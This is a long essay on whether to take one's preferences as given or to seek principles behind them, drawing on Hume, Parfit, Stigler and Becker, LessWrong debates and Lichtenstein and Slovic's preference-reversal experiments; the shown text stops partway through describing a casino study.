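# Taking your preferences as given, or looking for the principles behind them

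## Two ways to find out what you want

People often do not know what they want, and there are two broad ways to find out. One is to ask yourself what you prefer in each choice and accept the answer. The other is to treat your answers as clues to the principles behind them, then use those principles to correct some of the answers. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have studied when each way is right, usually under other headings, such as rational choice or the method of ethics.

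A nurse has two job offers. A city hospital offers £46,000 a year, night shifts, a 50-minute commute and a ward full of rare and difficult cases. A clinic near her home offers £39,000, regular hours, a ten-minute walk to work and mostly routine cases. In the first way of deciding, she imagines phoning each employer to accept and notices that she would rather call the clinic. She chooses the clinic on that basis, and she doesn't need to explain why she prefers it.

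In the second way, she asks why the offers appeal to her. She imagines equal salaries and feels much the same, so pay matters little. The clinic attracts her because she would have evenings with her son, but she fears being bored there. Then she looks at her past choices. She once left a job with excellent hours because the work was dull, and she has never left an interesting one, whatever the hours. A principle that fits this record, "interesting work before convenient hours", favours the hospital. She still feels drawn to the clinic, so she has to decide whether to trust that feeling or the principle.

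The second way starts from the familiar point, made by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, that someone who prefers coffee usually does so because of something about it, perhaps the taste or the caffeine. Decision analysts have turned this into a technique, multi-attribute utility theory, which treats an option as a list of its relevant properties. The hospital job becomes something like (£46,000, nights, 50 minutes, varied work).

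The first way is also harder than it looks. The online essay *Preferences are confusing* compares liking a food with liking a job. People react to a mouthful of broccoli at once, and most have tasted a great many foods. A job has many more aspects, few people have had more than a handful of jobs, and the effects can take months to show. Even then, a worker who feels tired may not know whether the cause is the job or mould in their flat.

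### The brain as an oracle

The name for the first way comes from computer science. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Alan Turing (1938) imagined a machine with access to "a kind of oracle". The machine follows a fixed table of moves, as any computer does, except in one special state, where it sends a yes-or-no question to the oracle and the answer determines its next state. Turing said nothing about what the oracle was, except that it could not be a machine. Computer scientists still use the word for a black box that answers any question of a given kind in a single step, without showing how it got the answer.

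Treating your own brain as an oracle means asking it a question and accepting the answer as final, without demanding an explanation. You can still be methodical about choosing the questions and combining the answers. For example, ten job offers make 45 pairs, and someone who asks herself which offer she prefers in each pair could rank all ten without ever asking why, provided her answers don't run in a circle. Turing's oracle gives correct answers by stipulation. A large part of the dispute is whether a brain's answers about what its owner wants are also correct by stipulation, or can be wrong.

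We can call this the oracle method. The other, the principle-seeking method, treats your answers as evidence of more general principles, or as raw material for them, and may then use those principles to correct the answers. In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws much the same distinction between doing whatever seems reasonable in each case and doing what ethicists usually do, which Carlsmith likens to fitting a curve to data. Intuitions about cases are the points and a principle is the curve, and ethicists differ in how much accuracy they will give up for a simpler curve. The oracle method corresponds to a curve that passes through every point. A smoother curve misses some points, and whoever draws it has to decide whether those points were mistakes.

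So both methods use the same raw material, but they differ when a principle conflicts with an answer. The oracle method always keeps the answer and treats the principle as a useful summary at most, while the principle-seeking method sometimes rejects the answer.

Moral philosophers have a related debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), generalists think morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists deny it. That debate is about morality, so a particularist could still look for the principles behind her taste in jobs.

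### Verdicts, preferences and truths about value

A verdict is a person's answer about one case, such as "I prefer the clinic". A preference is the attitude of wanting one thing more than another, which the verdict is supposed to report. A preference always belongs to somebody, so "the clinic is the better job", said about nobody in particular, does not state one.

A person's verdict about what she wants can differ from her actual preference, since she may misreport or misjudge it. The "revealed preference" theory, popular among economists, doesn't allow for this difference, because it holds that preferences merely represent what people choose or are disposed to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains the choice.

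Some preferences rest on others. The nurse prefers a short commute because it gets her home by six, and she wants to be home by six because of her son. If you ask why she wants time with him, she probably has no further reason. A basic preference is a preference for something a person wants for its own sake. Economists make a similar distinction. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) describes how, in standard theory, "derived" preferences over actions can change with new information, while "fundamental" preferences over fully described outcomes stay fixed. If the nurse learns that the clinic will move across town in March, she may no longer prefer the clinic, but she will still want time with her son. The standard theory doesn't explain where fundamental preferences come from. It takes them as given, an inexplicable part of who the person is.

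Realism is the view that there are truths about what is valuable, which our judgements can get right or wrong, and anti-realism is the view that there are no such truths. Carlsmith compares the realist to a map-maker with a territory to get right. His own best guess is that ethics is a very general form of deciding what to do, with no territory behind it. An anti-realist can still think the nurse is wrong about what she wants, because that would be a mistake about her own psychology, but denies that there is any further fact about which job is worth wanting.

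### Any consistent ranking can have numbers

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a higher number means more preferred. A small example shows that it isn't a hidden master principle, though the phrase can sound like one.

Dietrich and List imagine someone choosing among four cakes, which differ only in whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy. This person puts health first and uses sweetness to break ties. We can add a second person, who ranks the same cakes in an order that follows no such rule.

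| Cake | First eater | Second eater |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet and healthy | 4 | 1 |
| Healthy, not sweet | 3 | 3 |
| Sweet, not healthy | 2 | 4 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 |

Both columns are equally valid utility functions. Writing the second column took no insight into the second eater. You just rank the cakes by that eater's preferences and number them from the bottom up.

The same procedure works for any finite set of options if the ranking meets two conditions. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the person ranks at least one as high as the other (ties are fine). Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Write A ≼ B for "B is at least as good as A". A utility function u represents the ranking when

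u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when A ≼ B,

and for a finite set such a function exists just in case the ranking is complete and transitive. The proof idea is short. A ranking without gaps or loops puts the options in a line, with ties sharing a place, and anyone can number the places in a line.

Real people may not meet the conditions. *Decision Theory* gives the example of comparing two more people becoming literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty. It is not obvious that a rational person must have a view on that. The nurse, too, may have no view on how her two jobs compare.

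When the conditions do hold, your preferences always have a utility function, but they may not follow a simple principle. Four cakes can be ranked in 24 different orders without ties, and every order has a utility function. A rule that gives sweetness and health each a fixed weight, positive or negative, and adds them up can produce only 8 of those orders, whatever the weights. Ten options have more than three and a half million orders, and each of those has a utility function too. So you can't tell from the fact that somebody has a utility function whether a short rule lies behind it.

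The first eater's rule also gives rankings other than the original one. In Dietrich and List's model, different properties matter to a person at different times. When the first eater is thinking only about sweetness, the two sweet cakes tie for first place. When only health is on their mind, the two healthy cakes tie for first, and when neither is, all four tie. One way of weighing the properties therefore gives four rankings, including the original, while the column of numbers gives only the ranking it was made from.

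The numbers in the table also record only order, so 1,000, 12, 11, 0 would represent the same eater as well as 4, 3, 2, 1. To measure how much more someone wants one thing than another, decision theorists use gambles. Suppose you would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and rather in Bangkok than Amsterdam. You are also indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and you value a lottery at the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances, then Bangkok's value is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The differences between these values measure how much more you want one trip than another, and we can calculate them without knowing what you like about any of the cities.

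In *How Not to be Stupid* (2009), Psy-Kosh, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, explains the ordinal version of this construction and then warns readers that any simple rule for producing the ranking will get their preferences wrong, because their preferences are complex. This is a claim about people that the mathematics neither proves nor disproves. Psy-Kosh's advice draws on both methods. Readers should work out what they want in specific cases and, where their decisions conflict, see which deeper principles seem right and extrapolate from them.

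### Principles that produce and principles that justify

"The principle behind her choices" can mean a generating principle, which is a rule or mechanism that produces a person's verdicts, or a justifying principle, which is a rule that gives good reason for the verdicts it covers. A principle can be either one without being the other.

Suppose the nurse looks back at ten job adverts that she marked as attractive and finds that each had a photograph of a sunny building. "Prefer the job with the sunny photograph" fits all ten verdicts and may well have produced them, but it is a poor reason to take a job. "Take the job that lets you look after your son" is a good reason to choose the clinic, and it would still be one even if she had never thought of it and had chosen the clinic only because of the photograph. A single rule can both produce a choice and be a good reason for it.

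The distinction is similar to the one philosophers draw between normative reasons, which favour an action, and motivating reasons, which are the reasons for which someone acts (*Reasons for Action*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). A generating principle can be harder to notice than a motivating reason. For example, the sunny photograph can draw someone to a job without being their reason for taking it.

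You can be unaware of the principle behind your judgements even when it is a respectable one. Psychologists long assumed that people whose moral judgements match the principles of philosophers and lawyers must be applying those principles consciously. But Cushman and Greene (2011) point to research showing that, in at least some cases, people judge in line with a prominent philosophical or legal principle without being explicitly aware of it.

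Much of the dispute between the two methods comes from confusing these meanings. Someone who discovers the rule that produces her verdicts may conclude that she ought to apply it to new cases, but that conclusion is unwarranted if the rule is about photographs. Someone else may reject a verdict because a silly mechanism produced it, even though a good reason could still support it. A person who can give no reason for her verdicts may decide that nothing systematic produces them, an inference that Cushman and Greene's cases undercut. The opposite error is to assume that the reasons people give must be what moved them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports that some researchers think people often form an overall preference first and supply the particular reasons afterwards.

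### The steps

Anyone who sets out to learn what they value has several things to settle, and the choice between the two methods returns at each.

1. Decide whether a preference can be wrong. David Hume thought reason could not condemn a desire as such, and if that is right, principles may have little to correct.
2. Collect verdicts, and find out how steady they are.
3. Look for principles. The usual procedure is to adjust verdicts and principles to each other until they fit, a state that philosophers call reflective equilibrium.
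4. Ask what licenses preferring simple principles to complicated ones. Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, argues that the most natural justification for building moral theories with virtues like simplicity and explanatory depth presupposes realism, and that an anti-realist may have no justification at all.
5. Settle conflicts, when a principle you find convincing and a verdict you cannot shake disagree.
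6. Decide when to stop reflecting. Further thought might improve your values, or it might replace them with somebody else's.
7. Choose what a machine should learn, if you want it to act on your behalf: the choices you make, or the reasons you make them for.

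## Whether a basic preference can be mistaken

The nurse wants time with her son for its own sake, so news about the clinic could change her mind about the job but couldn't show that she is wrong to want that time. If basic preferences can't be mistaken, principles can only correct her beliefs about the jobs and about herself. But if a basic preference can be mistaken, she might report hers accurately and still be wrong to have it.

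### Hume's test

The best-known argument that basic preferences can't be mistaken comes from Book 2 of David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. One deals with relations between ideas, as arithmetic does, and it moves nobody by itself. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what will pay his debt. The other kind deals with cause and effect. It tells us how to get what we want, but if we cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that they were connected would not move us. Hume concludes that reason alone cannot produce a desire. It cannot hold one back either, because only a contrary impulse can do that. Hume thinks that when people describe a conflict between reason and passion, the conflict is really between two passions, and they mistake the calmer one for reason because it causes so little disturbance.

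Hume also argues that a passion can't conflict with the truth. A belief can be false because it is a kind of copy of how things are, but a passion doesn't copy anything. When I am angry, he thinks, my anger no more refers to anything else than my height does.

This goes too far, since people are usually angry at someone, and a wish for a quiet evening is surely about a quiet evening. But the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave an example in *Intention* (1957) that preserves most of the point. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. If the man's list has butter on it and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and he wouldn't fix it by changing the list. If the detective wrote "butter", the detective's list is wrong. Both lists are about groceries, but only the detective's has to match what the man bought. Desires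 resemble the shopper's list. A realist will answer that desires have something else to match, namely what is worth wanting, and the example can't settle whether there is any such thing.

Hume thinks a desire can be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or it may lead us to choose means that won't achieve the end. I may long for a fruit because I think it tastes excellent, and when you convince me that it doesn't, the longing stops. Even then, strictly speaking, only the false judgement was unreasonable. Hume counts no other desires as unreasonable. He says it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to ...", to accept total ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease, or to want what I myself admit is the lesser good.

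Bernard Williams updated the test in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams thinks the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he believes he does, and that belief would explain why he drank it. On Williams's view, what we have reason to do depends on our desires after we remove those that rest on false beliefs and discard any false beliefs about how to satisfy the rest.

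Williams thinks reasoning from desires involves more than finding the means to an end. A man who wants an entertaining evening has to work out what would make it entertaining, and the dinner or film he settles on would be the entertainment itself, not a means to it. He may have to rank desires that conflict, or find an order in which he can satisfy them all. Imagining an outcome vividly may also give him a new desire or remove an old one. But the process has to start from something he already cares about. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James, whose family insists that he must join the army because the men of the family always have. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams holds that if no sound deliberation could lead Owen from his own motives to enlisting, he has no reason to enlist, whatever his family says.

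### Where belief ends and desire begins

Hume and Williams both need to distinguish what people believe from what they want, because they allow criticism only of beliefs. In a LessWrong post, *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, asked what justifies this distinction. Decision theorists usually represent preferences with a probability function for beliefs and a utility function for values. Dai drew on an observation by Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, that two probability functions can represent the same preferences, and that you can mix the two until it is no longer clear which one represents beliefs.

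In the example of Hume's fruit, someone can eat or leave a fruit that may be sweet or sour. The table gives probabilities for both the person's choice and the fruit's taste.

| Outcome | Chance (first description) | Value (first description) | Chance (second description) | Value (second description) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats it, sweet | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| Eats it, sour | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.175 | 0.57 |
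| Leaves it | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.450 | 0.89 |

In the first description, eating the fruit is worth 1.2 on average and leaving it is worth 0.8. Multiplying each chance by its value gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. These add up to 1, so they can serve as a second set of probabilities, q, alongside the original set, p. The average value of any option is its q divided by its p. For eating, that is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2.

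The second description replaces p with the average of p and q. An option that scored r now scores r/(½ + ½r), which increases with r, so the ranking of the options stays the same. Eating now scores 1.09 and leaving scores 0.89.

The two descriptions agree on every preference but describe different people. The first person thinks that the fruit, if eaten, is as likely to be sweet as sour, and cares a lot which it is. The second thinks it is about 68% likely to be sweet and cares less. If half of all such fruit is sweet, then by Hume's test only the second person has a false belief.

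Dai concluded only that nobody understood the line between beliefs and values well enough to rule out its being an accident of human evolution. In practice we can look beyond people's preferences and ask them what they think the odds are. But someone who looks only at choices can't always tell whether a strange choice comes from a strange belief or a strange desire.

### The man who ignores Tuesdays

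In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. No strange belief explains this preference. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar.

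The man passes both of Hume's tests, and his preferences can also be consistent. When he plans, he can rank any two operations without going round in a circle. Parfit still thinks he is irrational, because he prefers the worse pain only because it will come on a Tuesday, and that is no reason to prefer it. For Parfit, our reasons to avoid agony come from what agony is like, which is the same on any day. Plenty of people care less about pain next year than about pain tomorrow, and philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. A person might at least try to argue that distance in time matters.

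Sharon Street, an anti-realist, replied in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She thinks a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values, so she has to accept that a consistent eccentric might have very odd reasons. She argues that the man seems plainly irrational only because Parfit's description leaves so much out. A blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), sets out the two ways Street fills it in, and then objects.

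In one version, the man's indifference ends at midnight on Monday. He wakes up on Tuesday horrified by the operation he has booked. His earlier selves have arranged for him to suffer so that the rest of the week goes well, and they need to make sure he can't cancel, because he would. He seems less like one irrational man than like two people sharing a body, and the Monday man may be guilty of cruelty to the Tuesday man rather than of bad reasoning.

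In the other version, he stays indifferent to pain on Tuesday, during the operation. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that some odd evolutionary history has made him detached from pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might be detached from the heat of burning coals. He feels the knife but doesn't mind it, so it would be sensible for him to have his operations on Tuesdays.

The blogger objects that Indy doesn't really care what day it is. In a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. Like anyone, he just prefers pain at times when it won't make him suffer. To test whether the day itself matters to him, we have to keep the experience the same. Suppose he must choose between suffering intensely on Tuesday and suffering moderately on Wednesday, and a machine will give him the complete experience of suffering on Tuesday, if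 necessary by making him believe it is Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he picks Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

The objection seems right that Street's Indy is not the man Parfit needs, but it doesn't prove that Parfit's man is irrational. The blogger relies on intuition for that claim. Street can reply that our horror at the man's choice shows how deeply human beings mind suffering, but not what reasons a creature who didn't mind it would have. Neither side can persuade the other with a new case, because any new case would appeal to the same intuitions.

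The example is useful even if you take no side. Two rules fit everything Indy had chosen before the machine arrived: "ignore pain on Tuesdays" and "ignore pain that won't make me suffer". He could easily have believed he followed the first when he really followed the second. So if one of your preferences looks arbitrary, you may have described it wrongly. Suppose the nurse notices that she always turns down Thursday shifts. She probably has nothing against Thursdays and might find that the manager she can't stand works that day.

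### One set of tastes for everybody

If two people have the same income and face the same prices, but only one buys opera tickets, economists usually say that they have different tastes and look no further. George Stigler and Gary Becker thought this was giving up too early. They called their 1977 article "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum", Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", but gave the proverb a new meaning. They proposed that there is no arguing about tastes, just as there is no arguing about the Rocky Mountains, because both will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On this view, if two people behave differently, the economist should look for a difference in prices, incomes or skills.

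To make this work, Stigler and Becker put the basic preferences one level down. People don't want concert tickets for their own sake. They use tickets, time and know-how to produce something they do want, which Stigler and Becker call music appreciation. A person's utility is

U(M, Z),

where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. M depends on the hours spent listening and on "music capital", the skill and experience that make an hour of listening worthwhile. Past listening adds to this capital. The function U never changes.

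Suppose a listener's time is worth £10 an hour. When she is new to music, an hour gives her one unit of appreciation, so a unit costs her £10. After a few years, an hour gives her two units, so a unit costs £5. Suppose also that she always wants 400/p² units when each costs £p. At first she wanted 4 units, which took 4 hours. Now she wants 16, which takes 8 hours. Her friends say that she has developed a taste for music, but Stigler and Becker would say that music has become cheaper for her.

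Harmful addiction works the other way round. Past use of heroin lowers the capital, so each dose produces less euphoria. Suppose a dose costs £10 and gives a new user one unit of euphoria but a habitual user half a unit. Suppose also that the user wants 4 × √(10/p) units, where p is the price of a unit, so the number wanted falls only slowly as the price rises.

| Person | Cost of one unit | Units wanted | Hours or doses |
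|---|---|---|---|
| New listener | £10 | 4 | 4 |
| Practised listener | £5 | 16 | 8 |
| New heroin user | £10 | 4 | 4 |
| Habitual heroin user | £20 | 2.8 | 5.7 |

The habitual user takes more heroin and gets less out of it, with the same preferences as before. The result depends on how strongly people respond to price. If the user cut back on euphoria as sharply as the listener stocked up on music, the habitual user would want one unit and take only two doses. Stigler and Becker concluded that heroin use grows with exposure because demand for euphoria responds weakly to its price, and that people who explain the weak response by the addiction have cause and effect backwards. (The numbers leave out one part of their theory, in which people also take into account how today's listening or drug use will change their capital later.)

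The theory makes economists look for explanations they might otherwise have skipped. But nobody can measure music capital apart from the listening it is meant to explain. If two sisters grow up with the same records and lessons and only one likes opera, a defender can always say the other started with less capital. So the claim that everyone has the same tastes is partly a decision about what to count as a taste. Stigler and Becker admitted they couldn't prove their thesis directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much it explained. But even if U predicts everything the listener and the addict do, it is at most a generating principle, because it gives neither of them a reason to do it.

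The music example suggests that a single experience can mislead someone trying to find out what she wants. A woman who hates her first opera may be describing her evening accurately, but she has learned only what opera gives her without training, not what it would give her after ten more. Stigler and Becker would say that her basic preferences will be the same by then, while most people would say that they might have changed. Either way, her reaction to the first opera is weak evidence about whether to sign up for a course.

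### First causes, gaps and unfinished programs

Stigler and Becker take people's basic preferences to be settled. In 2009, a LessWrong discussion about the nature of probability turned into an argument about whether they are. Dai remarked that there are arguments about what one's preferences should be, though much weaker ones than the arguments about what to believe. The commenter DanArmak asked how there could be any, since preferences seemed to be a kind of "unmoved mover", the philosophical term for a first cause that nothing else sets in motion. Arguments can show that your preferences conflict, or that a lesser goal doesn't serve a greater one, but a huge range of possible preferences would pass both checks. And someone who knows what she wants has no reason to invite other people to change it, because she would probably be worse off by the standard of what she wants now.

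Dai replied that this might be true of an ideally rational agent, but that humans don't start with well-defined preferences, and arguments change the ones they think they have. "How can I find out except by looking for and listening to arguments?" Dai asked. Dai thought it made little sense to fill the gaps at random, or to declare oneself indifferent wherever one has no view, in order to resemble an ideal agent at once. DanArmak largely agreed about humans and preferred not to use the word "preferences" for what they have. Hunger and tiredness affect people's decisions about what to value, and people can't easily prevent this.

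Nesov disagreed with both. In his view a preference is fixed, and our knowledge of it changes. He compared it to a computer program. The code already determines whether the program will ever stop, but you can read it and run it indefinitely without finding out. Turing proved that no general method can answer that question for every program. An argument can therefore work like a step in a proof, which helps you reach an answer without altering it. Nesov admitted that arguments can also change what a person wants, and he counted that as a loss by the standard of the original preference. But someone who refuses to listen to any argument may never learn much about what she wants, so a person has to weigh the risk of changing her preference against the risk of not understanding it.

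Suppose a colleague tells the nurse that she should put interest first because she will spend most of her waking life at work, and the nurse is convinced. On Dai's view, she may simply have formed a preference where she had none. On Nesov's view, either she has discovered what she wanted all along or her colleague has talked her out of it.

It would help to know whether the nurse would have reached the same conclusion if another colleague had spoken to her first and argued for evenings at home. If the order of the two conversations decides the outcome, they can't both have uncovered an answer that was already there. If the order makes no difference, that fits Nesov's view well but doesn't prove it, since two arguments could also create the same new preference in either order. The comparison with a program is weak here because a programming language has exact rules for running code, while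 the nurse has no comparable rules for telling which conversations run her program and which rewrite it.

### The slogan

LessWrong has a slogan, "the utility function is not up for grabs", for the idea that reason can't overrule what you want. The idea predates the wiki page of that name. In a comment under *Zut Allais!* (2008), an essay by LessWrong's founder, Yudkowsky, on inconsistent choices between gambles, a reader called tcpkac wrote that what people care about is subjective and irrational, but that once they have chosen their outcomes, the best way to reach them is "perhaps" by the rules of probability. The wiki page existed by October 2009. According to LessWrong's record of the edits, Zack M. Davis created it and first introduced the phrase with "Concisely", then changed that to "Hence the saying". The page gives no source for the saying, so the words may be older.

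In both versions, decision theory helps you to win and doesn't specify what counts as winning, but the exceptions differ. In Davis's first version, rationality could correct what you thought you wanted only if the thing you wanted was logically contradictory and so couldn't exist. Nesov rewrote this to cover cases in which what you thought you wanted "failed to reflect what you actually wanted", and kept inconsistency as a second exception. This was a big change, because Davis's wording puts any coherent answer about what you want beyond criticism, which is close to the oracle method, while Nesov's allows that you can give a coherent answer and be wrong about what you actually want.

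People also disagreed about what "up for grabs" meant. On LessWrong's discussion page in 2012, the user DanielLC suggested that the slogan had things backwards, since evidence and starting assumptions determine your beliefs, but you are free to have your own utility function. Nesov answered that you can't change your utility function either, because it is part of the statement of the problem, like the probabilities you start with before seeing evidence.

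So the slogan rules out telling people that they must value money or a long life to be rational. It still allows criticism of a preference for the wrong means, or of a false report of what you want. The slogan states Hume's conclusion and contradicts Parfit, who thinks that a preference can be irrational in itself, but the page gives neither Hume's reasons nor any argument against Parfit.

The slogan also assumes that you have a utility function. Suppose a woman would like the world's chickens to survive, but wouldn't accept even the smallest risk to her grandmother's life to save them all. If losing the chickens would lower her utility by 1 and losing her grandmother would lower it by a million, a one-in-ten-million risk to her grandmother would lower her expected utility by only 0.1, so she should accept that risk to save the chickens, but she refuses. Assigning a larger finite loss to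 her grandmother's death doesn't help, because some risk would still be small enough to accept. Her preferences aren't circular, but no utility function of the usual kind, which averages over chances, fits them. If the slogan is meant to protect what people want, it should protect her preferences too, but then it can't be about utility functions.

Someone can think value is subjective without accepting every preference as given. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) holds that value is relative to each individual, but that rational choice depends on considered preferences, which are based on enough experience and reflection. Such a preference also has to show both in what people do and in their attitudes. The woman who has sat through one opera may not have a considered preference about opera yet. Full-information theories go further and make the standard what she would want if she knew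 everything relevant.

### What there is to look for

If Parfit is right, the nurse can't stop once her answers are steady and she is sure they are sincere, because the same could be true of the Tuesday man. She also has to ask whether the features her preferences depend on could matter, which means looking for justifying principles. If Dai is right, some of what she is looking for doesn't exist yet, so looking for principles is partly a way of making up her mind. She should then be careful about whom she listens to, because she may have no earlier preference to go back to if the result is bad.

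If Hume is right, her basic desires can't be mistaken, but she still has to find out what they are. Most of her verdicts mix desires with beliefs about salaries, hours and colleagues, and to separate them she has to ask what she would still want if those beliefs were false. Some of her desires may also be hard to feel. Hume thought that calm passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, cause little emotion and show more in what we do. She might miss such a desire when she asks herself which job she feels drawn to, but notice it in her habit of leaving dull jobs.

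Past behaviour doesn't settle what you prefer. The LessWrong post *How to determine your utility function* points out that if your utility function matched what you already do, you would already be perfectly rational. It advises readers to look past their choices to what they really want.

Hume's argument supports only the claim that basic preferences can't be wrong. The oracle method needs a different claim, that people's answers about their basic preferences can't be wrong. But people can be mistaken about their preferences, just as many are mistaken about their blood group. Even a nurse who knew all her basic preferences could make a mistake in working out which job they favour. So someone who thinks basic preferences are beyond criticism may have as much searching to do as Parfit, and needs to know how reliable people's answers about themselves are.

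## Asking yourself, and how far the answers can be trusted

The simplest way to collect verdicts is to offer someone two things and ask which she prefers, as with the 45 pairs of job offers. She could rank the ten offers in at most 25 comparisons by comparing each new offer with the middle one in the ranking so far, then with the middle one of whichever half it falls in, and so on. But she would never answer a question that her earlier answers already settle, so she couldn't contradict herself and wouldn't notice if one answer was a slip. Comparing all 45 pairs can catch such mistakes.

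Another way is to ask someone the most she would pay for something, or the least she would accept to give it up. People may bluff, as they do when they sell a car. In 1964 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak described a procedure that makes bluffing pointless. You own a ticket and name your lowest selling price. The experimenter draws an offer at random, and if it is at least as high as your price, you sell for that amount. Suppose the ticket is worth £20 to you. If you ask for £25 and the offer is £22, you keep a ticket worth £20 when you could have had £22. If you ask for £15 and the offer is £17, you have to sell the ticket for £3 less than it is worth to you. So you can't do better than to name £20.

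The standard gamble uses lotteries like the one between Cardiff and Amsterdam to measure how strong a preference is. Suppose the nurse's best outcome is the hospital job without the night shifts, and her worst is staying where she works now. She imagines choosing between the clinic for certain and a gamble that gives her the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. At p = 50% she would take the clinic, at 90% the gamble, and at 70% the clinic again. At 80% she can't choose, so on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the clinic is worth 0.8. When she replaces the clinic with the real hospital job, including its night shifts, she can't choose at 65%, so that job is worth 0.65.

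We can predict a third answer from these two numbers. Suppose the gamble offers the clinic or her present job, and the alternative is the real hospital job for certain. She should be unable to choose when p × 0.8 = 0.65, which makes p about 81%. If she can't choose at 60%, that gives the hospital job a value of 0.48 instead of 0.65, and at least one of her answers doesn't fit the method. She may have answered carelessly, or she may not weigh chances the way the calculation assumes.

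### Why you might take the answer as final

One argument for the oracle method is that nobody has better access than you to what you want. The nurse's sister can only go by what the nurse says and does, while the nurse also knows how she feels when she imagines the night shift.

Another argument, from Hume, is that a desire can't be false because it isn't a claim. *You are not too “irrational” to know your preferences*, an essay by a therapist, applies this to everyday wants. A woman may want a partner who sometimes washes the dishes, even if the partner earns five times as much as she does and their time is "worth more", and this want is neither rational nor irrational. But if she adds that a partner who won't wash the dishes doesn't love her, she is stating a belief that can be wrong.

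The essay also argues that a preference doesn't need an explanation to be valid, partly because much of what people know is hard to put into words. The nurse might visit the hospital and leave uneasy because the staff on the ward never looked at each other, but be unable to say what bothered her. If she counted only the reasons she could state, she would ignore her unease. Asking for reasons can even make some judgements worse.

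These arguments work best for what a person feels now. But the same essay calls wants complex forms of "predicted pain and pleasure", and predictions can be wrong. *Preferences are confusing* gives the example of durian, a strong-smelling fruit. Before you first taste it, looking inward is hardly a better guide to whether you will like it than the share of new foods you have liked so far. The nurse can be sure that she feels drawn to the clinic this evening, but to choose a job on that basis, she also needs to know whether she would feel the same if she asked herself on another day or in another way.

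### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Someone with a single set of preferences should rank two things the same way whether she chooses between them or puts a price on each. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), using pairs of bets that each contained a safe bet and a long shot. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

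In the first experiment, 173 male students chose one bet from each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. They rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

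Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, often crudely. Some multiply the prize by the chance of winning it and ignore the loss, which gives $5.28 for the long shot and $3.96 for the safe bet. A choice has no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this account. Of the two amounts, only the possible loss affected which bet people chose, and only the prize affected how they priced the bets.

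Careless answers can't easily explain the pattern. Suppose each person truly prefers one bet in each pair but sometimes reports the wrong one, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. Let p be the share of cases in which the true preference is for the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated p(1 − p) from their results and got 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in their three experiments. Since p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, no value of p fits. Sampling error might push the estimate a little above a true value of 0.25, but then p would be one half and both kinds of reversal should be equally common, which they weren't.

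In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money after long individual instruction, and most still reversed. Lichtenstein interviewed one of them about a safe bet and a long shot that were each worth about 385 points on average. He had chosen the safe bet three times out of three, but he priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript, he admits that this was strange. Lichtenstein showed him how someone could use his answers to take 149 points from him repeatedly, by selling him the long shot, swapping it for the safe bet and buying that back. He saw the point at once, but both answers still felt true to him. He said he would lower the 550 only to make himself "look rational", because 399 points wasn't what the bet was worth to him, and he wouldn't be happier playing the long shot than the safe bet.

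The effect also appeared outside the laboratory. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) set up a game in a Las Vegas casino with a professional dealer and a roulette wheel. The 44 people who finished it, including a sheep rancher, an Air Force pilot and seven casino dealers, played with their own money.

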